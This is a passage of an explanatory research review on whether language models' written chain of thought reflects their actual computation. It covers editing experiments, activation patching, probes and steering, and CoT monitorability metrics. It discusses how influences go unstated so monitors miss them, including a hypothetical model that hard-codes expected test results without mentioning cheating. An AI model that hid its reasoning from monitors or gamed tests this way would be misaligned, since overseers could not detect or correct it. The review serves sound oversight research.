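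All but the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, recovered nearly every time. In one example, a model was looking for a two-digit number when its reasoning turned to slavery and the US Constitution. It wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that this was a different subject, and returned to the problem. A program that only carries out a list of steps couldn't have done this. The reasoning text was more like the plans that Agre and Chapman preferred, which people could reinterpret as they went.

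Most of the models wrote more after a false fact or an irrelevant paragraph than they otherwise would have, in some cases more than twice as much, so these results don't show that they ignored the changes. But the final answer depended more on which model continued the reasoning. QwQ-32B, a strong model, solved 97.1% of the problems when it continued altered reasoning from the smallest model. The smallest model solved 67.1% when it continued altered reasoning from QwQ, barely more than the 65.3% it solved when continuing its own.

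Paraphrasing the reasoning so far did the most damage overall, although the researchers checked that the paraphrases preserved its meaning. In the 2023 result, paraphrasing made almost no difference. The damage to the newer models may have come from losing expressions of doubt rather than hidden information. About 15% of sentences in their ordinary reasoning expressed doubt, with phrases like "let me check". The paraphrases contained about half as much doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. The reasoning also became shorter in seven of the nine models, by about 60% in three of them.

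To test whether doubt helps, von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after their changes to the model's reasoning. When they had inserted unrelated text 10% of the way through its reasoning on a logic problem, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems solved by 20.5 percentage points. For most other changes, it added less than 4 points. A few words can therefore change the result by prompting the model to check its work, even if they contain no information about the problem. Searching the text only for necessary facts would miss this effect.

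Because every model could solve every problem, a model whose reasoning had been damaged could often start again from the question. We should expect models to recover less often on problems near the limit of their ability.

### Swapping the activations at a stated step

In all these experiments, a changed answer is only weak evidence that the model used the altered step, because the alteration might simply have confused it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) designed a task in which each change implies a specific new answer, and they made the change inside the network instead of in the text.

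Their prompts contain facts about made-up words. A small example of the same kind would be:

```
The dax of Orlim is Velto.
The fip of Velto is Morrin.
The fip of Sallen is Tarbo.

Question: start at Orlim, take the dax, then take the fip.
```

The model has to write each intermediate result as a numbered step. Here it writes Velto, then Morrin, and answers Morrin. Since the words are meaningless, the model can't have learned the answer in training.

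The researchers then make a second prompt in which one fact is different, say "The dax of Orlim is Sallen". The model now writes Sallen at step 1, and they record the activations at one layer while it processes that word. Then they return to the original prompt and reasoning, where the word at step 1 is still Velto, and replace the activations for Velto with the recorded ones. This is called *activation patching*. If later computation takes the result of step 1 from that position, the model should now look up the fip of Sallen and answer Tarbo. If the model got its answer without using the written step, it should still answer Morrin.

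In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of 851 swaps made at layer 8 of 36 produced the predicted answer. The effect had disappeared by layer 20, presumably because information from the step had already reached the later words at earlier layers.

They included several controls:

- Patching the same activations into random positions produced the predicted answer about 11% of the time.
- Patching after the model had given its answer never changed the answer.
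- Patching in a word from an unrelated problem rarely made the model answer with that word (1–15% of the time).
- Patching the fact in the prompt, instead of the written step, produced the predicted answer 83% of the time.

The last control gives a rough ceiling for the method, because the answer must depend on the facts in the prompt. The written steps came close to it, at about 93% of the ceiling. (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane give 96%, which doesn't quite match their other figures.)

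For comparison, they changed "Velto" to "Sallen" in the text of step 1 in the same problems and let the model continue. The model gave the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. In 111 cases only the text edit worked, and in 14 cases only the patch did. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the model's own steps matter, by 11.4 percentage points overall and 20.2 points on the easiest, two-step problems.

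Some of that gap may come from the patching, so the true figure could be above 76.9%. Text editing exceeded the 83% ceiling, so patching misses some cases where the information matters. The researchers patched only one layer at a time, so the network could still get the original word from earlier layers. They also had to cut one of the two words short when the words had different numbers of tokens.

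The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps. Its best result was 54.8%, and its results fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that the smaller model's steps increasingly become narration as problems get longer.

A simpler explanation is that the smaller model makes more errors. A trial counts as a success only if the model carries out all the remaining lookups correctly after the swap, and the smaller model got only 120 of the 250 original problems right in the required format, compared with 224 for the larger model. Its results for text editing also fell steeply with length, even though the new word was in the text.

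In this experiment the larger model relied on its text more, the reverse of what Lanham and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Their larger models could answer many school science questions without writing out their reasoning, whereas a chain of lookups through made-up words is hard for either Qwen model to follow without writing out the steps. A model's size may matter mainly because it affects which problems the model can solve without written reasoning.

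The lookup task is very artificial. Each step is a single word in a fixed place, and the model doesn't need to repeat it, so the text is much less redundant than ordinary reasoning. The results come from two small models in one family and may not hold for mathematics, programming or robot tasks.

### How an edit can create its own effect

Suppose the robot's prompt says that the key is in the hall, and the model writes, "The key is in the hall." A researcher deletes the model's sentence, and the robot still goes to the hall. In a second test, the researcher changes the sentence to "The key is in the kitchen", and the robot goes to the kitchen. These results seem to conflict because the robot didn't need the sentence in the first test but followed it in the second.

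The model may normally take the location from its own most recent statement and use the prompt only when there is no such statement. In that case, the original sentence did cause the model to send the robot to the hall, and deleting it only made the model use the prompt instead.

But the model may normally take the location from the prompt. In its training text, a later statement that contradicts an earlier one is often a correction, so when the researcher's edit contradicts the prompt, the model follows the edit. In that case, the original sentence, which did not contradict the prompt, had no effect on the robot's route. The edit changed the route only because the researcher inserted a statement the model would not have written.

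Both explanations predict that the robot will go to the kitchen, so we can't tell from the text edit alone which is right. Patching activations helps somewhat, because the visible word stays the same and the model has no written correction to reread. But the patched activations still conflict with the facts in the prompt, and the network may resolve that conflict in the same way. So some of the 76.9% could also be cases in which the model's own step would not have mattered.

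After a deletion, the model can still find the same information elsewhere, whereas a replacement introduces information that points to a different answer. This may partly explain why replacing steps changed most answers in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment, while deletions changed few in Nikankin and colleagues'.

An edit can also fail to change the answer even though the original text mattered. If its reasoning is edited to read "The key is in the kitchen", a reasoning model might write, "Wait, the prompt says it's in the hall," and send the robot to the hall. This could happen even if the model would have relied entirely on its own sentence had that sentence been left alone.

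## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

Editing a chain of thought shows how a model responds to altered text, but not when it arrived at its answer. To find that out, researchers examine the model's activations before it writes anything, or stop it partway through its reasoning and make it answer.

### Reading the answer before the first word

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small non-reasoning models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as one in which Ralph speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion follows from some clues, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible.

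Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at that last colon for 500 questions of each kind, let the model write its reasoning and answer, and sorted the recordings by the answer it eventually gave. Their probe is the difference between the two averages:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

This difference, w, is a direction in activation space. The more closely the activations for a new question point along w, the more strongly the probe predicts that the model will end up answering "yes".

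They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a question the model will answer "yes" above one it will answer "no". Guessing scores 0.5. Every model's probe scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social questions, but the range was 0.81–0.96 on sports and only 0.69–0.88 on logical deduction.

These probes did more than detect the correct answer. Gemma 2 2B got only 77% of the anachronism questions right, yet its probe scored 0.997 at predicting the model's answers. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have mispredicted whenever the model was wrong, so this one must have detected something closer to what the model was going to say.

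Written reasoning also generally improved accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models may have worked out those answers while writing. One exception is Gemma 2 9B, which gained the most from reasoning on these problems but also had the best probe for them.

### Pushing the model towards the other answer

A probe can read information that the model never uses, so Cox and colleagues also intervened. At every token after the prompt, they added a multiple of w to the activations at one layer:

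x̃ₜ = xₜ + αw

This is called *steering*. A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". Any large push might reduce the model to guessing, which would change a yes-or-no answer about half the time, so the researchers also pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Pushing along w changed answers more effectively for every model and task, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models.

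The reasoning sometimes changed to suit the new answer. One model correctly answered "no" when asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion didn't follow from it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then answered that it was implausible that limes were the cheapest.

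Cox and colleagues argue that false premises so well fitted to the answer show intact reasoning rather than a general breakdown. But in a random sample of 200 steered responses, their judge found only 47 with false premises and a conclusion that followed from them. It found 40 with true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 with both faults. It classed the other five as sound, which must be a mistake because all the answers were wrong. Many of the steered responses therefore contained confused reasoning, not just false premises.

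In the lime example, the answer may have bypassed the reasoning. But the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may instead have made the wrong option more likely at that point. Stopping the push just before the answer would help to separate the two explanations, which the researchers leave to future work.

### A leaning or a decision

For each model and task, Cox and colleagues also altered the reasoning in 50 correct responses. They either replaced it with an ellipsis or had GPT-5 edit it to imply the wrong answer. The table gives ranges across the five models.

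| Task | Probe AUC | Answer changed when reasoning removed (%) | Answer changed by false reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social questions | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

The anachronism results count against the claim that the answer was already settled. The probes could predict the answer almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed their reasoning to reach it, but false reasoning overrode it more than half the time. Cox and colleagues say the model holds its early answer "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn it.

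That sounds more like a leaning than a decision. Suppose a probe on the parcel robot's model predicts "hall" before the model writes anything, and the robot then goes to the hall 99 times out of 100. The probe would be equally accurate whether the early activations determined the destination directly or through a sentence the model wrote, because the model's text normally agrees with its early leaning. Inserting a false sentence makes the text disagree with that leaning, and on anachronisms the answer then usually followed the text.

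The removal test has a similar weakness. On logical deduction, the three Qwen models gave the same answer without any reasoning at least 90% of the time, although their probes scored no higher than 0.78. Perhaps the answer was already in the activations in a form that this simple probe couldn't detect. But the question was still in the prompt, so the model may instead have worked out the answer only when it had to give one.

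Cox and colleagues repeated the probing and steering on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe scored above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there. They suspect that reasoning models decide more while they write, though the steering method may just have been too weak.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At each stage of the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

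- A probe combined activations from all the tokens so far. (Probes on a single token's activations did little better than chance.)
- They cut the reasoning off and forced the model to answer.
- Another language model, the *monitor*, read the reasoning so far and reported whether it indicated an answer.

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On the science questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers compared how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, a weaker contrast between the two kinds of question.

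Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident but keeps writing as though it weren't. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, a probe put its confidence in option B above 90% from the first step. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but that confidence did not change.

Such passages could be checks on the answer rather than the show that "performative" suggests. A check that confirms an answer leaves it unchanged, so it looks useless whenever the first answer was right. In another example, R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3. It first applied the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in option B reached 90% before R1 corrected the error and changed its answer. Stopping it at 90% would have produced the wrong answer.

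Such mistakes are uncommon at higher confidence. When the researchers stopped R1 on recall questions as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, the model kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

They also looked at steps where the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization. They claim that these steps occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence, but this overstates their own figures. In R1's most confident responses to recall questions, 2.0% of steps were of this kind, compared with 4.5% in the rest. Words like "wait, actually" are therefore some evidence that the model was unsure, but they also appear in confident responses. The researchers found no consistent order between these words and the changes in confidence.

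### What happens after the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the answer settles. They stopped three open-weight reasoning models after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the probability of its first token. If pᵢ is that probability after sentence i, the sentence's contribution is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

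and the *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. Suppose the probability is 0.20 with no reasoning, then 0.22, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after the first four sentences. The third sentence raises it by 0.60, so the boundary is there.

In real responses the rise was often nearly this abrupt. For GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. That model reached its boundary after 43–68% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, while a Gemma 4 model often reached its own after 13–23%.

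Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found a large effect of difficulty. The studies may not conflict, because Scalena and colleagues discarded every response where the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This would remove many of the easy recall questions on which R1's answer seemed to be settled at once.

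They call the sentences after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that these sentences have little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition math problems, each by at most 5, and forced the model to answer again.

| Numbers altered | Same answer after changes before the boundary (%) | Same answer after changes past the boundary (%) |
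|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion. When they altered the later sentences, the model could still use the correct reasoning before the boundary. When they altered the earlier ones, they also removed everything after the boundary, including anything that might have made up for the changes. With half of the later numbers wrong, 28% of the answers changed, so the model still uses those sentences, even if they may add nothing when they agree with the answer.

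The boundary is also easier to identify in hindsight. Before the boundary, models sometimes gave a different answer with fairly high confidence (about 0.69 on average) and later abandoned it. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer measures only what the model would say if stopped. The later text could still be useful for something else, such as answering a follow-up question.

### Training the extra steps away

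In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) tried to train models not to write these extra steps. Their method, ProFIL, first stops a model after each step to find the earliest point at which it would answer correctly. It labels every later step as "theater" and trains a probe to recognize such steps from the activations of a fixed copy of the model. ProFIL then trains the model on problems with reinforcement learning. Each correct response would normally earn a reward, but ProFIL cancels the reward when the probe's average score for the response is too high.

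Parekh and Goyal report that theater fell by 11–100% across four sets of tasks. The 100% drop was on school math problems, where the probe flagged three of 500 responses (0.6%) from the ordinarily trained model and none after ProFIL. On recall questions, the share fell from 1.6% to 0.8%. The only clear change was in programming, where the share fell from 26.7% to 7.6% of 131 responses. Each training method had only one run.

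These figures come from the probe the model was trained against, so the model might have learned to avoid detection by the probe without writing less padding. Parekh and Goyal therefore had GPT-4.1 judge programming responses without seeing the probe's scores. It rated 49 of 100 ordinary responses as faithful, and 73 of 100 after ProFIL. Another judge, however, compared responses in pairs and found the ordinary one more padded in only 57% of programming pairs but 71% of math pairs. The probe had found almost no theater in math, so it and this judge evidently don't measure quite the same thing.

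ProFIL may also have made the programs worse. The headline comparison uses the best accuracy reached during training, which was 37% with ProFIL and 30% without it. In the final test, the model trained with ProFIL solved 18.3% of the problems and the model trained without it solved 21.4%. The difference is only four problems, but it does not support the claim that ProFIL improves programming.

Penalizing length alone shortened the programming responses but raised the share the probe flagged to 37.4%. ProFIL seems to target something more specific than length, but it can only remove text that comes after the answer is available. If the robot's model settles on the hall before writing anything, a short false explanation could pass the filter as easily as a short true one.

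### Reasoning about the wrong maze

All these studies concern models that had already learned to write sensible English. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch so that they could control what the reasoning looked like. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. For the reasoning, they used the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. A line such as

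```
create 3 4 c5 c7
```

means that the search has reached cell (3, 4), five moves from the start and an estimated seven from the goal. Because every line has an exact meaning, a program can check whether the whole trace is a valid search.

One model learned from half a million mazes, each with its own search trace and solution. Another learned from the same mazes and solutions, but with the traces shuffled so that each maze came with another maze's trace. A third learned from mazes and solutions without traces.

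| Training data | Mazes solved (%) | Valid traces among solved mazes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0 | no traces |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3 | 0.0 |

The irrelevant traces helped as much as the correct ones. On a different, cave-like type of maze, models trained with irrelevant traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for those trained with correct ones. But mixing in a small proportion of irrelevant traces lowered accuracy, so consistency may matter more than correctness.

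Further training that rewarded correct solutions didn't reliably make the traces more valid either. For the model trained on correct traces of the cave-like mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

So a trace can improve a model's answers even if it describes no part of how to solve the problem. Correct traces may still affect the answers through their content. The model trained on them nearly always wrote a valid search before a correct path through the first kind of maze, and this experiment can't show whether it used that search to find the path. The models were also small and had one narrow task. A large model that writes out a multiplication may depend much more on its text.

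### Computation with nothing written

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested filler again, which hadn't helped the model in the 2023 experiments. They showed 13 recent models ten worked examples, then had them answer problems immediately, without reasoning. In one version, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between each problem and its answer. The sequence was always the same, so it carried no information about the problem. The table gives percentage accuracy on two tasks.

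| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Four-digit multiplication, no filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained more on arithmetic, 30 points, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler into its responses, and they warn that selection effects may have distorted the result. Counting didn't help Qwen with multiplication, but some other filler sequences did. Filler also helped Claude Opus 4.5 follow an added instruction that depended on a simple property of the product, which the model had to work out before writing anything.

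Baherwani and colleagues call this "invisible reasoning". But the filler can't always have been a place to work on the problem, because one of the gains in multiplication survived when they prevented Qwen from using any of the preceding text while it processed the filler. Perhaps the filler helped there by changing the position of the answer or how the model distributed its attention. Their interpretation more closely fits the result on another task, counting the variables in a piece of code, where a probe could read the correct answer better from the activations over a list of animals than from those without filler.

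The results without filler are better evidence of hidden computation than the gains from adding it. Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied two four-digit numbers correctly 72% of the time with no written steps. A person would need to write down partial products or hold them in memory, but the model's text contained only the answer. If the same model writes out its steps for such a problem, a reader can't assume it needed all of them.

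### What a trace can be a record of

A chain of thought does not record the computation behind it the way a robot's execution log records events in the order they happened. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes "reasoning tokens", which carry the state of a computation from one run of the network to the next, from "reasoning text", the same tokens as a person reads them in English. The tokens may carry that state well even if their English meaning is a poor guide to it.

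Some parts of a trace are more likely than others to be a record of the model's computation. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the reasoning made little difference to performance, and concludes that the text mainly stores intermediate results. When the task was to multiply two five-digit numbers, replacing some of those results with special tokens gave slightly better performance than the original text. Each token stood for a complete number, which a person couldn't have read from it.

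So a model that writes out a partial product has a fair chance of using that number later. "I need to recall the term" is less informative, because R1 wrote it when a probe could already predict R1's answer. If the robot's model writes "Let me check whether the key is in the hall or the kitchen", the supervisor shouldn't assume that the model is undecided. Stopping the model there and forcing it to choose would be a better test, though this would show only which answer it currently leans towards.

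Trace length is also an unreliable guide to a problem's difficulty. In Valmeekam and colleagues' experiments, the model's traces tended to be longer for harder mazes of the kind it had trained on, but on unfamiliar mazes the correlation between length and difficulty was only 0.02. Length was more informative in Scalena and colleagues' study. On one set of math problems, GPT-OSS 20B's responses averaged 688 tokens when it first settled on an answer other than its final one, compared with 306 when it went straight to the final answer.

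## What reasoning can omit even when the answer depends on it

Many of the unfaithful explanations described so far came from questions the model could have answered without writing anything. Some researchers argue that the text is much more revealing on harder problems, where the model may need it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) restate this argument in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*; Emmons and another group had made it earlier that year. According to this argument, if a task is hard enough, the model can solve it only by reasoning in writing. The writing is then part of the computation, so a reader can find out what the model is doing.

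The intended reader is usually a monitor, a program that flags signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a programming task.

### What the argument assumes

The argument combines four claims:

1. The model can't do the task without written reasoning.
2. The text therefore carries part of the computation that produces the answer.
3. The monitor can understand that part of the text.
4. Whatever the monitor is looking for is in that part.

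Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, could often multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. As models improve, fewer tasks will require written reasoning.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the transformer's architecture links needing the reasoning text to computing with it. Inside the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model writes it as a token and then processes that token. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text somewhere.

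The architecture doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the reasoning text. Korbak and colleagues expect that people usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

The fourth claim is the weakest. Suppose the parcel robot's model can locate the two keys only by working through a page of clues in writing. Once it has placed one key in the hall and the other in the kitchen, it can choose the kitchen because of the manager's preference without mentioning the manager. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reasoning on hard tasks must appear in the text, but other relevant reasoning may not.

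### Evidence from hard problems and hard hints

Emmons and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the reasoning of five models on difficult problems, including graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The *legibility* score measures whether the user could follow the text, and the *coverage* score measures whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same output. For correct answers, the models' average scores ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and from 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage.

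These scores suggest that people can understand the text, but they are little help in detecting an influence the text omits. Claude's schoolbook account of 36 + 59 would get the maximum score for coverage, and Emmons and colleagues say that their scores don't measure faithfulness.

Hints allow a more direct test because researchers can choose how much work it takes to use one. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Arav Dhoot reports a replication of the original experiments by Emmons's group, with 11 models from six families. When the hint was simple, the rate at which each model gave the hinted answer without disclosing the hint was higher than the rate at which it chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the model had to do some computation to use the hint, the rate of undisclosed hinted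 answers fell to about the no-hint rate.

This is good evidence that models find it hard to use a complicated hint without writing about it. But the fourth claim was almost bound to hold in this test, because using the hint was itself the work that required writing. The result may not extend to an influence that takes no work to follow, such as the manager's preference, even when the problem is hard for other reasons.

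### Predicting a property instead of explaining an answer

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even if they omit some of what affects a decision. Its experiments suggested that they might.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, define *monitorability* as how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behavior from what the monitor can observe, such as the chain of thought. The property might be whether the model cheated or used a particular theorem, or whether a hint influenced its answer.

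Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may use 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its text is an incomplete account of the computation, but a monitor that can also multiply 2 by 2 can easily follow it. Guan and colleagues care about faithfulness only when its absence makes monitoring worse, partly because they think faithfulness may be impossible to measure.

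The monitor also has to be right only about the chosen property. The false sentence "The kitchen is closer" is enough to predict where the robot will go, but it is useless for detecting the manager's influence. So calling a model monitorable doesn't mean much unless you name the property.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses 13 evaluations built on this definition. It reports that in almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The notable exception was Scruples, where monitorability was very low. Scruples tests whether the reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user.

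OpenAI also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped the monitor, but most of the useful information was in the reasoning the model wrote before replying rather than in the reply. A user who asks a model to explain its answer and sees only the reply may therefore learn less than a monitor that also reads the reasoning.

### Four levels of necessity

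In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) think the argument from necessity conflates several situations. They separate four levels. The table illustrates them with a monitor that has to detect whether a patient's age influenced a diagnosis. A "step" is one run of the network, which produces one token.

| Level | What the model needs | Example |
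|---|---|---|
| 0 | It may not need written reasoning at all. | The case is easy enough to diagnose at once. |
| 1 | It needs written reasoning to reach the answer. | It has to convert the laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but can then take age into account in a single step. |
| 2 | It needs the written reasoning to process the property itself. | Age slightly biases the reasoning about other things and can't have its effect separately. |
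| 3.m | It needs at least *m* steps in a row that are mainly about the property. | It has to spend at least *m* consecutive steps on the patient's age. |

Each level includes the previous level's requirements. In the example with the clues, the manager's preference is at Level 1 because the model has to write out its reasoning to find the keys but not to choose between them.

The same distinction applies to misbehavior. In one of Bürger and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a model needs written reasoning to discover that a programming task is too hard for it. It can then decide, without further reasoning, to cheat by hard-coding the results that the tests expect. A monitor could read the model's long written reasoning and find nothing about cheating.

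Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable at Level 3.m if *m* is large enough, at least if training hasn't discouraged the model from disclosing things. They think the original experiments by Emmons's group were very likely at this level, which would explain why monitoring worked almost perfectly there. Their own experiments are at Levels 1 and 2.

### Counting influences that go unstated

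Bürger and colleagues needed problems that a model could solve only with written reasoning, and on which a single fact made a noticeable difference. One of their sources was a set of 2,138 patient records from the 1980s, each with one of ten thyroid diagnoses. They turned each record into a paragraph with 22 attributes, such as age, sex and hormone levels. To measure the effect of one attribute, they compared the model's answers with and without the sentence that contained it.

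For each record and attribute, they estimated three probabilities of the correct diagnosis:

- p₁₁ is the probability with the attribute in the prompt and with written reasoning.
- p₀₁ is the probability without the attribute but with written reasoning.
- p₁₀ is the probability with the attribute when the model has to answer at once.

They counted the reasoning as necessary if p₁₀ was below 0.01. They also required p₁₁ to exceed p₀₁ by more than 0.08, because smaller effects are hard to tell from noise.

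From these they calculate

R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

which is the smallest share of the correct answers that the attribute must have influenced. A second model then judges how often the reasoning behind those correct answers actually uses the attribute. Repeating the patient's sex in an opening summary doesn't count. If *a* is the share of correct answers whose reasoning passes, the monitorability score is

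M = min(1, a / R)

Suppose the model gives the correct diagnosis in 500 of 1,000 responses when the prompt includes the patient's sex, and in 400 of 1,000 when it doesn't. Then p₁₁ = 0.50, p₀₁ = 0.40 and

R = (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20

So the patient's sex must have influenced at least 100 of the 500 correct answers. If the reasoning uses it in only 10 of the 500, *a* is 0.02 and M = 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10. This means the influence appears in the reasoning at most a tenth as often as it occurs.

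R can greatly underestimate how often the model relies on a piece of information. If the model relied on the patient's sex in all 500 correct answers but could have reached 400 of them from other evidence, R would be 0.20. This makes the test lenient, because the text has to disclose the influence only at rate R.

The method also can't identify which 100 answers the patient's sex influenced. As with the loan applications, the effect appears only in the totals, so someone reading a single diagnosis can't tell whether sex mattered.

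Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, point out a consequence of this for high scores. They define an answer as caused by the attribute if the model would not have given it otherwise, and show that the share of caused answers that the monitor catches lies between two bounds:

max(0, (a + R − 1) / R) ≤ share caught ≤ min(1, a / R)

The upper bound is M. In the example, if the reasoning used the patient's sex in 100 of the 500 correct answers, M would be a perfect 1. But the lower bound would be 0, because the model might have got all 100 of those answers right anyway. Even if the reasoning used the patient's sex in 450 of the 500, we could be sure only that the monitor caught at least half of the caused answers.

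A low score is much easier to interpret, because M is the highest catch rate compatible with the data. If M is 0.10, the monitor catches at most 10% of the caused answers.

### The patient's sex in thyroid diagnoses

Bürger and colleagues' main results are for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. On the thyroid records, M was close to zero for two attributes, even where the reasoning was necessary. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and whether the record had "a query about thyroxine use" influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never used either attribute.

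These percentages are averages over only the records where the attribute had an effect above the threshold, so they don't mean that the patient's sex influenced 19% of all the model's diagnoses. In a follow-up test on one of the ten diagnoses, only 13 records qualified for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query. But on those records the reasoning almost always omits the attribute, and this is unlikely to be the judge's mistake. For each failure, the researchers read ten responses in which the judge had found no use of the attribute, and they agreed with the judge every time.

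Clear failures also appeared for age and sex in a set of synthetic medical cases. When the task was to guess an athlete's sport from a short profile, the score for the host city was also below 1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers don't know why the model leaves the patient's sex out of its reasoning. It may use different normal hormone ranges for men and women without saying so. Sex may slightly bias its reasoning about other things, or the model may work out the relevance of sex internally and not write it down. The first would hardly bother a doctor who uses the same ranges, but bias would, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

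All the influences they counted raised the chance of a correct diagnosis. A reader who checks only whether the answer is right will have no reason to look for the factor the reasoning omitted, as with the helpful hints in Cornish and Rogers' logic puzzles.

### Whether the influence passes through the reasoning

These results establish necessity only at Level 1. The model might have worked through the hormone levels in writing and then taken the patient's sex from the prompt just before answering. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning the model had written without access to the patient's sex. They forced an answer at 20 points in the text and found the earliest point after which the most likely answer stayed the same.

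At that point they added the patient's sex to the prompt but kept the existing reasoning fixed, including its activations. The model then had a single step to use the new fact before it answered. If sex normally influenced the answer at the end, this step should have been enough to produce most of the usual effect.

Adding the information at the last step produced about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. If including sex normally raises the share of correct diagnoses by 10 percentage points, adding it at the last step would raise that share by only 0.7 points. The researchers conclude that the information affects the answer largely through the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2 or higher.

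Their conclusion seems right, though the point they chose may exaggerate it. By then the model has just settled on an answer, and one more fact might not change it, even if the same fact could have changed the decision a few sentences earlier. The researchers also measured the effect at other points, and on average it was close to zero at the start and end of the reasoning and larger in between.

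Bürger and colleagues' result supports Zaman and Srivastava's finding that an influence can act through reasoning that never mentions it. The task Bürger and colleagues used requires written reasoning, and the influence passes through that reasoning, but the monitor still can't detect the influence. Developers therefore can't avoid omissions by monitoring only tasks that require written reasoning, as they could if omissions occurred only in post-hoc rationalizations.

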